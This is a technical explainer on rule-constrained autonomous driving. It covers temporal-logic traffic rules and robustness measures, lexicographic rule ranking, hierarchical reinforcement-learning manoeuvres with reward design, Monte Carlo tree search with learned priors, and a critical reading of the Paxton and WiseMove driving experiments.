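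A rule's meaning depends as much on how its propositions are defined as on where its brackets go. Suppose three cars are waiting at a crossing and the ego vehicle is second in line. If `higher_priority` meant "higher priority than some other car", the ego vehicle could go before the first car because it has priority over the third. If it were alone at the crossing, it could never go, because there would be no other car to have priority over. The proposition has to mean priority over every other waiting vehicle, but the formula does not show which definition is used.

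The stop rule similarly depends on using `has_stopped_in_stop_region` rather than `stopped_now`, another WiseMove proposition, which is true only while the car stands still. With `stopped_now`, the legal drive above would fail at step 4, because the car would be moving inside the region again and would have to stop a second time before leaving.

The rule about a clear intersection, `G(in_intersection => intersection_is_clear)`, can also blame the wrong driver. If the ego vehicle enters correctly and another car then runs its stop sign, the intersection is no longer clear and the ego vehicle has broken the rule. A version that applies only on entry avoids this:

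`G((not in_intersection and X in_intersection) => intersection_is_clear)`

### How far is a rule from being broken?

A car that rolls past a stop sign at walking pace violates an LTL rule in the same way as one that passes at full speed. A planner searching for a better trajectory needs a measure of which is worse, and signal temporal logic (STL) provides one. STL replaces propositions with comparisons between measured quantities, such as "the gap is at least 6 metres", and gives the temporal operators time limits. For example, `F[0,5] p` means that p holds at some point in the next five seconds.

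Each formula then has a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the trace satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative if the trace breaks it. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, give the standard definition:

- For a comparison, robustness is the margin. A gap of 9 metres satisfies "at least 6 metres" by 3.
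- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" the largest.

If the gap to the car ahead is 9, 7, 6.5 and then 8 metres, the rule "always at least 6 metres" has a robustness of 0.5, because the smallest gap is 0.5 metres above the limit. If the smallest gap were 5 metres, the robustness would be −1.

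For the stop sign, a rule might require a speed of at most 0.1 m/s at some point within five seconds. A car that slows only to 0.3 m/s has a robustness of −0.2, and one that never drops below 10 m/s has −9.9. The time limit also solves the problem with liveness, because a check can detect a violation after five seconds instead of waiting indefinitely to see whether the car eventually stops.

Robustness also has limitations. "And" may have to compare half a metre of clearance with half a metre per second of speed, so the result depends on the choice of units. "Always" records only the worst moment. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give the example of two cars that swing equally far out of their lane to pass an obstacle. Both have the same robustness, even though one returns to the lane and the other stays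 out.

Their remedy is a measure that also counts how long a violation lasts. Averaging over the rules would be worse than taking the minimum. They show that if one rule is badly broken at −100 and another is barely satisfied at 0.1, the average is about −50, which understates the violation.

### When no manoeuvre obeys every rule

Traffic rules sometimes conflict. Wu and Lyu describe a car that must yield to an approaching ambulance, never cross the double yellow line, and keep a minimum distance from everything around it. In a narrow or partly blocked lane, the car may be unable to follow all three rules, and a planner that must satisfy every rule finds no solution and stops. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis blocking an ambulance in San Francisco and, more recently, a similar event in Austin.

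Neither Paxton and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues rank their traffic rules. Breaking any of them ends the drive in failure, just as a collision does. This works when the car has a legal manoeuvre available, but if every option breaks some rule, the rules themselves provide no basis for choosing a minor offence over a crash.

One solution is to put the rules in order of importance. *Formal methods to comply with rules* (2023) suggests, for example, that keeping clear of pedestrians could rank above staying in lane. Halder and colleagues show how a planner can use such an order. A broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the car has three rules, from most to least important: avoid collisions, make progress, stay in lane. Each possible trajectory gets a cost for each rule, where 0 means that it obeys the rule and higher numbers mean worse violations:

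| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A: passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C: passes, gets furthest, does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E: stays in lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D: stays in lane and collides | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner compares the rows column by column, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. It starts with the collision column, which eliminates D. It then eliminates E, which does worst on progress. A, B and C are equal on progress, so the planner compares them on the lane column and picks B. The car breaks the lane rule, the least important of the three, because staying in lane would make it do worse on a higher-ranked rule.

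Adding up the costs would be unsafe because D and E would both score 5, so hitting the vehicle would be no worse than waiting behind it. Weights can fix this, but Halder and colleagues object that suitable weights vary between situations and take a lot of tuning. They instead combine the costs into a single number, giving each rule its own block of binary digits. In the example, the number is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane, which is 5 for B, 6 for A, 7 for C, 20 for E and 48 for D. This is the same order as in the table, and an ordinary optimiser can minimise the number.

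This works because the costs are rounded to whole numbers, which puts nearly equal values in the same band. Without rounding, a trivial difference on an important rule would outweigh everything below it in the ranking. A trajectory with costs of 3.005 and 100 would rank above one with costs of 3.006 and 2. Trajectory C, which gets slightly further than B, could then win even though it never returns to its lane. But the designer has to choose the bands, and a difference of one band still overrides any violation of a lower rule.

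Halder and colleagues use this planner only after ordinary planning has failed to find a legal trajectory. They recommend that a human safety operator or an automatic verification system approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Wu and Lyu object to ranking the rules in any fixed order because the right compromise can depend on the situation. They divide the rules into those the car must never break and those it may bend. Each rule that may be bent gets an allowance δ, which lets its robustness fall to −δ instead of 0. The planner looks for the smallest total allowance that makes some trajectory possible, and this total is zero when the rules do not conflict.

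Several trajectories can tie for the smallest total. Crossing the line by one metre uses the same allowance as crossing it by 0.6 metres and passing a cyclist 0.4 metres too closely, but the danger is different. Wu and Lyu therefore compare the possible trajectories by the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision times its severity times that person's vulnerability. This leaves a set of trajectories, none better than another on every count, and the designer still has to decide how the car should choose among them.

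## How are the manoeuvres trained, and what do the rule checks add?

Both groups first train a low-level policy for each manoeuvre, then keep those networks fixed while they train the high-level policy. In both stages, the monitor's rule checks affect the reward.

### Two stages

In the first stage, each network trains on one manoeuvre in situations built for it. Paxton and colleagues train Default on roads where the car's own lane is clear. In an early version of WiseMove's code, Lee starts KeepLane with the car up to a quarter of a lane width off centre and up to 30 degrees off course, so that the network has an error to correct. Both groups use DDPG for one million steps, which is about 28 hours of driving at ten steps per second. WiseMove ends each of these training drives after 20 seconds.

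The networks are small. Paxton and colleagues use a single hidden layer of 32 units, which means a few thousand weights at most. The two outputs are an acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² and a steering rate between −1 and 1 radian per second. The inputs are a hand-picked description of the scene:

- ten numbers about the ego vehicle, such as its speed, target speed, distance from the lane centre and previous command
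- eight true-or-false facts, such as whether the car has stopped in the stop region and whether the intersection is clear
- five numbers about each neighbouring vehicle (its relative position in two directions, speed, acceleration and waiting time at the stop sign), plus true-or-false facts about it

There are up to six neighbours: ahead and behind in both lanes, and to the left and right on the cross road.

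WiseMove gives each network only some of its features. In Lee's early version, Follow receives ten numbers about the ego vehicle and four about the vehicle ahead. KeepLane receives nothing about other vehicles.

A DDPG actor always gives the same command in the same situation, so random noise is added during training to make the car try others. Paxton and colleagues use noise that drifts gradually, so the car may brake slightly too hard for several steps in a row, whereas independent noise at each step would largely cancel out. The noise parameter falls from 0.3 to 0.1 over the first half of training. They also tried a continuous version of DQN for the manoeuvres, but it had trouble converging for some of them, so the published results use only DDPG.

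In the second stage, Paxton and colleagues use DQN to train on roads with up to six randomly placed cars, and in half of the drives another vehicle is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane. WiseMove trains its high-level policy for 200,000 steps, which takes about 50 minutes. According to the repository guide by Lee and colleagues, the success rate is about 90% after the full training but only about 75% after 100,000 steps.

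### What the reward measures

The reward has two parts: a running cost at every step and a terminal reward when the drive or manoeuvre ends. Written out, Paxton and colleagues' running cost is

cost = w₁e_y² + w₂e_θ² + w₃(v − v_ref)² + w₄ min(0, v_ref − v)² + w₅a² + w₆ȧ² + w₇ψ̇²

Here e_y is the distance from the lane centre, e_θ the error in heading, v the speed, v_ref the target speed, a the acceleration, ȧ the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and ψ̇ the steering rate. The weights w₁ to w₇ set how much each term matters. The fourth term is zero unless the car exceeds the target speed, so the penalty is larger for driving too fast than for driving too slowly. If w₃ and w₄ are both 1, the speed penalty per step is 8 at 2 m/s above the target and 4 at 2 m/s below it.

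In WiseMove, the return of a drive that ends after T steps is

V = −Σ γᵗ · costₜ + γᵀ · terminal reward

The terminal reward is a large bonus or penalty, like Paxton and colleagues' +200 and −200. In Lee's early code, the bonus also depends on how well the car completes the manoeuvre. A car that completes Stop earns 200 only if it is straight and centred, and about 156 if it is straight but half a metre off centre.

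In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers, including Paxton and colleagues'. They found that at least 13 used rewards for a style of driving as well as for its results, and they count the penalty for leaving the lane centre as an example. Such hints can speed up learning, but can also penalise good driving, such as moving over to give a cyclist more room.

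Knox and colleagues also calculate how high the crash risk must be before a reward function favours staying parked. None of the nine reward functions they could test this way required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Paxton and colleagues' function was not among the nine, but it gives +200 when a manoeuvre succeeds and −200 when it fails. By the same calculation, ignoring per-step penalties and discounting, attempting a manoeuvre is worthwhile if it succeeds more than half the time.

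*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) makes the crash penalty increase with speed, so hitting another vehicle at 10 m/s is penalised twice as heavily as hitting it at almost no speed. It also varies the weight of the penalty at random between simulated drivers, so the traffic includes both careful and reckless ones.

### Trouble repeating the 2017 training

Lee and colleagues trained the manoeuvres using only the information in the 2017 paper. Training often failed to converge, and they had to pick good policies from several attempts.

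The 2017 paper omits two important details, the weights in the running cost and the discount factor, though it gives the size of the terminal rewards and the length of a time step. According to the text, the cost also covers lateral acceleration and steering acceleration, but the printed formula contains neither. Such gaps are common. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

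Choosing the best of several networks is a reasonable way to get one that works. But the chosen network's success rate does not show how often training fails, which anyone repeating the work needs to know.

Lee and colleagues responded by adding more temporal logic rules to the training. In Lee's early code, each rule has a formula, a penalty and sometimes a switch that restricts the rule to the training of the low-level policies. Most of the added penalties are between 100 and 200. Stop, for example, incurs a penalty if the car halts before the stop region, and Follow incurs one if the car gets too close to the vehicle ahead.

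To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues trained every manoeuvre with and without the added rules for 100,000 steps, a tenth of the full training. They repeated this ten times, training a new network each time, and tested each network on 100 drives. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 drives, with the standard deviation across the ten networks in brackets:

| Manoeuvre | Without added rules | With added rules |
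|---|---|---|
| KeepLane | 15.8 (25.7) | 75.2 (37.9) |
| Stop | 45.7 (30.2) | 94.0 (10.6) |
| Wait | 0.0 (0.0) | 93.8 (6.1) |
| Follow | 58.2 (19.6) | 78.0 (17.9) |
| ChangeLane | 52.2 (35.7) | 93.7 (15.7) |

Wait improved most. Without the added rules, none of its ten networks succeeded in any test drive. The improvement for Follow is the least certain, at about 20 points with a standard error of about 8, compared with 59 points and a standard error of about 15 for KeepLane.

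Lee and colleagues write that their standard deviations show the results to be "robust and repeatable", which is fair for Wait with the added rules but not for KeepLane. The ten KeepLane networks must have differed enormously, because their standard deviation was 37.9, close to the maximum of about 43 possible with an average of 75.2. If they had all been equally good, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 4. Eight networks that succeed in 94 drives out of 100 and two that never succeed would give the same average and almost the same standard deviation. An engineer who trained KeepLane once could therefore easily have ended up with a useless network.

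The test switched all the added rules for a manoeuvre on or off together, so the results do not show which rule helped. Because training stopped early, they show that the rules speed up learning, but not how well the networks would have done after a million steps without the rules.

### The car that stood still

For KeepLane, Lee and colleagues identify `G(not stopped_now)`, which forbids the car from stopping, as the rule that made most of the difference. They describe it as a liveness constraint. Without the added rules, the car avoided the collision penalty by standing still, so it never completed the manoeuvre.

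An example with made-up costs shows why standing still can pay. Suppose that γ is 0.99, a successful drive takes 10 seconds, and a crash happens after 3 seconds. A stationary car loses 0.1 points per step until the drive times out at 20 seconds. With terminal rewards of +200 and −200, and ignoring the running costs of driving, the returns are:

- success: 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73
- crash: −200 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ −148
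- standing still: about −9

Driving is better than standing still only if fewer than 37% of drives end in a crash. An untrained network may well crash more often than that, so training pushes it towards standing still. It then gets little of the driving experience it needs to improve. The problem may be worse if KeepLane receives no information about other vehicles, as in Lee's early code, because the network cannot learn to brake for them.

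With a penalty of 200 for stopping, a car in the example that stops at once now gets about −200, which is worse than crashing three seconds later. But the car can still avoid this penalty by creeping along. One version of Lee's code therefore also ends the drive, with a penalty of 100, if the car is below a fifth of its target speed and still slowing down.

Knox and colleagues point out that the right collision penalty depends on how well the policy already drives. A penalty that is far too small for a fully trained policy can stop a policy early in training from driving at all. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

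The problem persists with newer training methods. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that policies trained without any positive reward for driving converged to near-zero speed. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found the same problem even with a popular reward that adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading. When they used larger batches of training data, the car's driving score was 2 out of 100, and it did not drive at all on many routes because a stationary car still earned high rewards for position and heading.

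Their solution was to reward the car only for the share of the route it completes, up to 100 for the whole route, so standing still earns nothing. A collision ends the drive and any further reward. The extra penalty for a collision is just 1, because a large one would make the car less likely to start driving early in training. With the same larger batches, this reward raised the driving score to 38. A later version reached 64 after training on 300 million steps, 300 times as many as were used for one WiseMove manoeuvre.

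### Rules in the reward and rules that are enforced

The added rules change what a network learns, but they do not constrain its commands after training. For example, the Follow network learns to keep its distance because getting too close reduces its reward. In Lee's early code, that rule is active only during low-level training, so it does not override the trained network's command if the car later gets too close.

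The program blocks any option whose preconditions fail, however high its estimated value. But the preconditions restrict only the choice of manoeuvre, so a network that is running KeepLane could still steer the car into the other lane.

A rule can also be useful in training even if the car shouldn't always follow it. A car that always obeyed `G(not stopped_now)` could never stop at a stop sign, so the rule applies only while certain manoeuvres are being learned.

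Some newer methods adjust the penalties automatically. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use monitors that produce a cost whenever the car breaks a rule. Each rule has a limit d on its average cost J, and a weight λ that the program updates during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

Here α is a step size. The weight, and with it the penalty, grows while violations exceed the limit and shrinks once they fall below it. Engineers therefore don't have to tune the penalties by hand, but they still have to choose the limits, and because these limits apply to averages, they permit some violations.

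In the CARLA simulator, the stricter version of this method had a collision rate of 0.143, compared with 0.262 for ordinary training. Each figure comes from only three training runs, with standard deviations of about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance. The more relaxed version completed 24% of its routes on average. A variant that penalised only collisions, without temporal logic, completed 27%, though its results varied far more between runs. The experiment gives little evidence that the temporal rules themselves helped.

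Enforcing safety checks can prevent collisions even when the car has had no training. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* tested a car that chose at random among actions that a safety check had approved in advance. The car had no collisions in the simulated scenarios, but it took 3 to 4.5 times as long to reach its goal as a trained policy limited to the same actions.

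## How does tree search look ahead before a manoeuvre is chosen?

The trained high-level policy picks an option from the current state without predicting what would follow. Tree search adds this prediction by simulating sequences of options and comparing the results.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks ahead by simulating a small sample of the possible sequences of options, concentrating on those that start well. Simulating every sequence would take far too long, because a car choosing among eight options once a second would have about a billion (8¹⁰) possible ten-second sequences. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006) introduced the most common form of MCTS in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They point out that if a search can rule out half of the actions at every level, searching ten levels deep takes about a thousandth of the work. Options also keep the tree shallow, because each one covers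 many control steps.

### Four steps, repeated

The root of the tree is the present situation. Each branch is an option, and the node at its end is the situation in which that option leaves the car. The program stores how often it has visited each node and the average result of each option tried there. It then repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, taking the option with the highest score at each node.
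2. Expansion: at a node where it may try something new, it adds another option as a branch.
3. Simulation: it runs the new option's low-level policy in steps of 0.1 seconds, moving the other cars too, until the option ends. The high-level policy then picks further options until the drive is over or the search reaches its time limit. This continuation is the rollout.
4. Backup: it adds up the rewards and updates every option on the path. If an option now has N results and the latest is q, its average Q changes to Q + (q − Q)/N.

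When the search in Paxton and colleagues' pseudocode returns to a branch, it looks up the stored outcome instead of simulating the option again. This is correct only if an option always has the same outcome from the same state. Lee and colleagues report that WiseMove's simulator is deterministic in this sense. An option's average therefore covers different later choices by the ego vehicle, but only one version of the other drivers' behaviour.

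After the last repetition, Kocsis and Szepesvári's algorithm chooses the action with the highest average, while other programs choose the one with the most visits. Paxton and colleagues execute the best path in the tree. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the tree to propose a set of safe trajectories, and a learned scoring function picks the most human-like one.

### Which option to simulate next

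The search has to divide its simulations between options that look good so far and options that it has hardly tried. Kocsis and Szepesvári give each option a score that combines the two considerations:

score(s, o) = Q(s, o) + C · √(ln N(s) / N(s, o))

Here Q(s, o) is the average result of option o in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to that state, N(s, o) is the number of times the search has tried o there, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the search has visited a state 20 times, trying one option 16 times and another 4 times. With C = 1, the bonuses are 0.43 and 0.87, so the search will try the second option next unless its average is at least 0.44 lower than the first's.

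The form of the bonus comes from statistics. Suppose an option has been tried n times out of t trials in total, and the results are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), the probability that the option's average exceeds its true value by more than the bonus is at most 1/t⁴. Results in a tree are not independent, because the choices further down improve as the search goes on, so Kocsis and Szepesvári allow a larger constant. They prove that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. The proof relies on the search continuing to try every action.

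Paxton and colleagues print the formula differently:

score(s, o) = Q(s, o) + C · √(log N(s, o) / (N(s) + 1))

The two visit counts have changed places. In the example, the bonus would now be 0.36 for the option with 16 trials and 0.26 for the one with 4, so the search would favour what it had already tried most. For an untried option the formula has no value at all, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The same version appears to stand in a Zoox patent by Kobilarov, Caldwell and colleagues (2020), *Trajectory Generation Using Temporal Logic and Tree Search*, whose inventors include three of the paper's four authors. It's probably a misprint, and it should not have affected the experiments, because Paxton and colleagues replace this bonus with another one:

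score(s, o) = Q(s, o) + C · P(s, o) / (1 + N(s, o))

P(s, o) is the prior, which measures how strongly the learned high-level policy favours the option. The idea comes from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. With C = 1 and a prior of 0.6, the bonus is 0.6 before the first trial, 0.3 after it and 0.2 after the second. The prior therefore guides the first simulations, and the simulated results count for more later.

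Paxton and colleagues illustrate the effect on a road with a stopped car ahead. When they gave the search a hand-written preference for staying in lane, it simulated several unnecessary collisions before it found a good path. The learned policy led it to a good path more directly.

Paxton and colleagues do not explain how they convert the DQN's estimates into the prior P. They call P a "predicted value" in one sentence and a prior probability in the next, but a DQN estimates returns, which are not probabilities and can be negative. Some conversion must be needed, because a negative estimate used directly as a prior would penalise an option most when the search had never tried it.

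Their formula also lacks a factor that later versions have. Hoel, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making*, use

score(s, a) = Q(s, a)/Q_max + C · P(s, a) · √(N(s) + 1) / (1 + N(s, a))

where a is an action and Q_max is the largest possible return. The square root makes the bonus of a neglected action grow as the search continues, so every action eventually gets another turn. Without it, the bonus stays the same until the search tries the action again, which may never happen. Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof therefore does not cover the formula that Paxton and colleagues used.

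### Adding options gradually

Trying all eight options at every node would soon leave few of the 100 simulations for each branch. Paxton and colleagues use progressive widening, which lets the number of options at a node grow slowly with its visits. Their pseudocode adds an option when the node has fewer branches than the square root of the number of earlier visits. The first option is added on the first visit and the others on visits 3, 6, 11, 18, 27, 38 and 51.

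In a search with 100 simulations, the root node thus has all eight options only from the 51st simulation onwards, and a deeper node with ten visits has three. Kobilarov and colleagues also allow higher roots of the visit count. With a fourth root, the root node would get its third option on visit 18 and its fourth on visit 83, so it would never have more than four options in 100 simulations.

The order in which the search adds options matters a great deal. The pseudocode does not specify it, but Paxton and colleagues write that they combine widening with the learned policy, which suggests that the search adds the options the policy ranks highest first. If so, it may never simulate low-ranked options deep in the tree.

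### What the rule checks do inside the search

At each simulated step, the monitor checks the traffic rules and the formula attached to the current option. A violation brings a penalty and makes the node terminal, which saves computing time because the program doesn't simulate what comes after. WiseMove also uses the options' preconditions to decide which options may appear at a node.

The penalty makes an option less attractive without forbidding it. Suppose the search runs ten simulations that begin with KeepLane. Nine earn 100 each, and one breaks a rule and earns −200. The average is 70, so KeepLane still beats an option that earns 60 every time. This can be reasonable, because the car chooses again when KeepLane ends and can avoid the bad continuation. But the rules affect the decision only through an average, so a violation that the search never simulates has no effect on it.

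Kobilarov and colleagues describe a stricter planner, which rejects trajectories that break a rule and picks the best-scoring of the rest. They also suggest a graded penalty, such as one based on how far past the stop line the car stops. Another module then refines the chosen trajectory using current sensor data.

### A small search by hand

The numbers in this example are made up. The ego vehicle is stopped in the stop region, 3 metres short of the intersection. A car on the cross road stopped first and is about to go. Another car has just crossed and is driving away in the ego vehicle's lane, so the preconditions allow KeepLane, Wait and Follow. The high-level policy gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Without a search, the ego vehicle would choose KeepLane.

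A result of 1 means a perfect crossing, and −1 means a rule violation. The search uses Paxton and colleagues' formula with C = 1, treats the average result of an untried option as 0, and adds options in the order of their priors. It therefore adds Wait in simulation 3 and Follow in simulation 6.

| Simulation | Scores beforehand | Option simulated | Result | KeepLane: average (visits) | Wait: average (visits) |
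|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KeepLane 0.60 | KeepLane | 0.4 | 0.40 (1) | – |
| 2 | KeepLane 0.70 | KeepLane | −1.0 | −0.30 (2) | – |
| 3 | KeepLane −0.10, Wait 0.30 | Wait | 0.5 | −0.30 (2) | 0.50 (1) |
| 4 | KeepLane −0.10, Wait 0.65 | Wait | 0.6 | −0.30 (2) | 0.55 (2) |
| 5 | KeepLane −0.10, Wait 0.65 | Wait | 0.4 | −0.30 (2) | 0.50 (3) |
| 6 | KeepLane −0.10, Wait 0.58, Follow 0.10 | Wait | 0.5 | −0.30 (2) | 0.50 (4) |

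In simulation 1, KeepLane accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second and moves the car 1 metre. The rollout happens to continue with Wait, so the car brakes, stops 1 metre short of the intersection and crosses when its turn comes. In simulation 2, the search continues with KeepLane instead, and the car enters the intersection 1.8 seconds after setting off. This is before its turn, so the monitor ends the branch. KeepLane's average drops from 0.4 to 0.4 + (−1 − 0.4)/2 = −0.3.

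The search then adds Wait to the list, and Wait's first result gives it a higher average than KeepLane. A program that picks the option with the highest average would switch from KeepLane to Wait after simulation 3, while one that picks the most visited option would switch after simulation 5, when Wait has three visits and KeepLane has two.

KeepLane's average is too low, since KeepLane followed by Wait earned 0.4. If the search tried KeepLane often enough, it would mostly choose Wait next, and the average would rise towards 0.4.

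The search never tries Follow. Follow's score stays at 0.10 however long the search runs, so the search would try it only if Wait's score fell below that. With Hoel and colleagues' formula, Follow's bonus would keep growing, and the search would try it within a few dozen simulations. Skipping Follow does no harm in this example, because it would also take the car into the intersection too early, but the search would have missed Follow even if it had been the best option.

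### How long and how far the programs search

Paxton and colleagues run 100 simulations to a depth of 10 seconds. Their program takes about one second per search, and they intend it to search once a second.

According to the guide by Lee and colleagues, WiseMove runs 50 simulations by default in a tree five options deep. Each option times out after a second, so the tree covers at most about five seconds. Braking from 25 mph takes slightly longer than that, so the tree can end while the car is still slowing down. The search also cannot try every sequence of options. If three options were available at every node, there would be 243 sequences of five, and 50 simulations could cover about a fifth of them.

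Even this small search is slow. The guide's estimate is 20 minutes for 20 drives, or about a minute of computing for a drive that lasts at most 20 seconds. In another version of the guide, the program builds and saves a tree, then uses it to drive. That would avoid searching during the drive, but few new situations would exactly match one in the tree, because up to six other cars are in random positions.

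### Where the simulated future comes from

The search needs a simulator, which Kocsis and Szepesvári call a generative model. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. For driving, it has to model the road, the car's response to its controls, and how other drivers react to the car.

In both central designs, this model appears to be the same simulator that runs the tests. Paxton and colleagues report that about a quarter of the search's running time goes to updating the world and computing what the other cars do, and they describe no separate prediction method. Lee and colleagues define a single function that moves the ego vehicle and all the others forward by one step. They write that randomness in training or planning comes only from randomly chosen control actions.

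If the search can predict exactly what every other driver will do, then once it finds a path without a collision or violation, the test drive will match the simulation as long as the car keeps to that path. A failure can then have only three causes: the search ended before it found a safe path, the danger lay further ahead than the search looked, or no safe path existed to begin with. On a real road, the predictions could also be wrong.

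Hoel and colleagues say that their search uses the simulator's own model, but they give the search less information. Each simulated driver has hidden settings, such as a preferred speed and a willingness to let others in, and accelerates with some random noise. The ego vehicle can detect only the positions and speeds of vehicles within 100 metres. The program keeps 500 guesses of the hidden settings and gives more weight to those that predicted the observed movements well. The search uses the most likely guess.

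When the model includes noise, the same action can lead to different states. Hoel and colleagues apply progressive widening to the number of simulated outcomes per action, and make all permitted actions available from the start. With their settings, the search has sampled eight different next states for an action after trying it 1,000 times. Its averages therefore reflect some of the variation in what other drivers might do, which a deterministic search cannot capture.

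### Letting the search train the network

In Paxton and colleagues' design and in WiseMove, the network guides the search but does not learn from it. Hoel and colleagues adapted AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program from Google DeepMind, in which the network and the search improve each other.

The ego vehicle is a 12-metre truck on a one-way highway with four lanes and about 20 cars. Every 0.75 seconds it chooses one of five actions: keep its current settings, raise or lower its cruise control setting, or change lane to the left or right. A network outputs a prior for each action and an estimate V of the state's value. When the search adds a new state, it uses V instead of running a rollout.

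Each decision follows 2,000 simulations. The program records π, the share of visits that each action received, and later z, the return that the truck went on to earn. It trains the network to reduce

loss = c₁(z − V)² − c₂ Σ π log P + c₃‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's weights and c₁ to c₃ are constants. The first part moves V towards the actual return, the second moves the priors P towards the visit shares, and the last keeps the weights small. If the stop-line search above served as training data, its visit counts of 2, 4 and 0 would move the priors for KeepLane, Wait and Follow from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 towards about a third, two thirds and zero. The next search would then start with Wait.

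In one of the two tasks, the truck starts in the leftmost lane and must be in the rightmost lane when it reaches an exit 1,000 metres ahead. Hoel and colleagues tested each method on the same 100 drives:

| Method | Drives that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Trained network without a search | 14% |
| Hand-written driver model | 54% |
| Search without the network, 2,000 simulations | 70% |
| Search with the network, 10 simulations | About 70% |
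| Search with the network, 2,000 simulations | 100% |

The network drove poorly on its own, but using it to guide the search made ten simulations as effective as 2,000 without it. In one situation, the truck was 300 metres from the exit with six cars in the other lanes, and could reach the exit only by slowing down before moving across. Only the search with the network found this solution, because the unguided search didn't look far enough ahead to reach the benefit of slowing down.

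Training took about 100,000 decisions, or around 20 hours of simulated driving, roughly a tenth of what the group's earlier DQN needed on a similar task. It did not necessarily take less computing, because each decision involved 2,000 simulations.

Before Hoel and colleagues' search begins, the program removes any lane change that would force the truck or the car behind it to brake too hard, and the cruise control keeps the truck from running into the vehicle in front. The reward covers speed and lane changes, with a bonus for reaching the exit in the exit task, but has no term for collisions. The search therefore helps the truck make good progress and reach its exit, while Paxton and colleagues and the WiseMove group rely on theirs to find collisions and rule violations.

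## What did the driving experiments find?

In 2017, Paxton and colleagues' full design completed 100 simulated test drives without a failure, and failed in 3 of 100 when a stopped car blocked its lane. In 2019, WiseMove succeeded in 98% of its test drives. Neither group ran all the comparisons needed to show which part of its design produced these results.

### One hundred random worlds

Paxton and colleagues tested their design in 100 randomly generated worlds with up to five other vehicles. In the harder variant, one more vehicle stood somewhere in the ego vehicle's lane, so the ego vehicle might have to merge into moving traffic to pass it. The high-level policy had trained on similar roads, so the tests show how the design handles new arrangements of traffic at a familiar crossing, but not new kinds of road.

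The group compared four ways of driving:

- The hand-written policy is the aggressive program that all the other cars follow. It uses no search.
- A single network, with 32 or 256 hidden units, controls the car for the whole drive, without options or search.
- Simple options are hand-written moves: turn left or right at constant speed, accelerate to the speed limit, or stop comfortably, abruptly or at the next goal. A tree search chooses among them.
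- Learned options are the manoeuvre networks, and again a tree search chooses among them.

In the versions with a search, the high-level policy that guides it is either set by hand or learned. The table gives the number of failures in 100 drives, with rule violations and collisions in brackets, and the average reward:

| Method | No stopped car: failures | Reward | Stopped car ahead: failures | Reward |
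|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written policy | 0 (0, 0) | 117.8 | 19 (0, 19) | 27.2 |
| Single network, 32 units | 4 (3, 1) | 103.2 | 45 (6, 39) | −51.0 |
| Single network, 256 units | 6 (3, 4) | 109.4 | 33 (4, 29) | −9.1 |
| Simple options, high-level policy set by hand | 7 (0, 5) | 105.5 | 34 (0, 25) | 9.3 |
| Simple options, learned high-level policy | 9 (0, 5) | 108.2 | 36 (1, 27) | 7.4 |
| Learned options, high-level policy set by hand | 4 (0, 4) | 124.2 | 11 (1, 9) | 83.7 |
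| Learned options, learned high-level policy | 0 (0, 0) | 137.8 | 3 (0, 3) | 95.2 |

Paxton and colleagues call the hand-set policy "uniform" in the tests of the simple options with a stopped car ahead, which presumably means that it favours no option.

The number of failures does not always equal the number of violations plus collisions. The 256-unit network had three violations and four collisions but only six failures, so one drive probably had both. With the simple options, up to nine failures involved neither a violation nor a collision. Paxton and colleagues don't explain these failures, but the car may have run out of time.

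### How good was the hand-written policy?

Without a stopped car, neither the hand-written policy nor the full design failed. The full design earned 20 points more reward on average, with a standard error of about 10, so that advantage is uncertain.

The hand-written policy crashed in 19 worlds with a stopped car ahead. Its description includes no lane changes, and it brakes too gently to avoid a crash if it starts at 25 mph less than 31 metres behind the stopped car. This may explain many of the crashes.

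It stopped safely behind the obstacle in most other worlds, according to Paxton and colleagues. They apparently did not count this as a failure, although a car that stays there never reaches the far end of the road. The drop from 19 failures to 3 with the full design therefore understates its advantage. Its much higher average reward, 95.2 against 27.2, fits this interpretation, but they do not report how many drives reached the end.

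However, the program used for comparison could not change lanes, which makes it a weak baseline on a road where the lane is blocked. The experiment does not show whether learning would beat a hand-written planner that could overtake.

### Which parts of the design helped?

Comparing the four versions with a search shows the separate effects of the options and the high-level policy. With a stopped car ahead, replacing the simple options with learned ones reduced failures from 34 to 11, and learning the high-level policy as well reduced them to 3.

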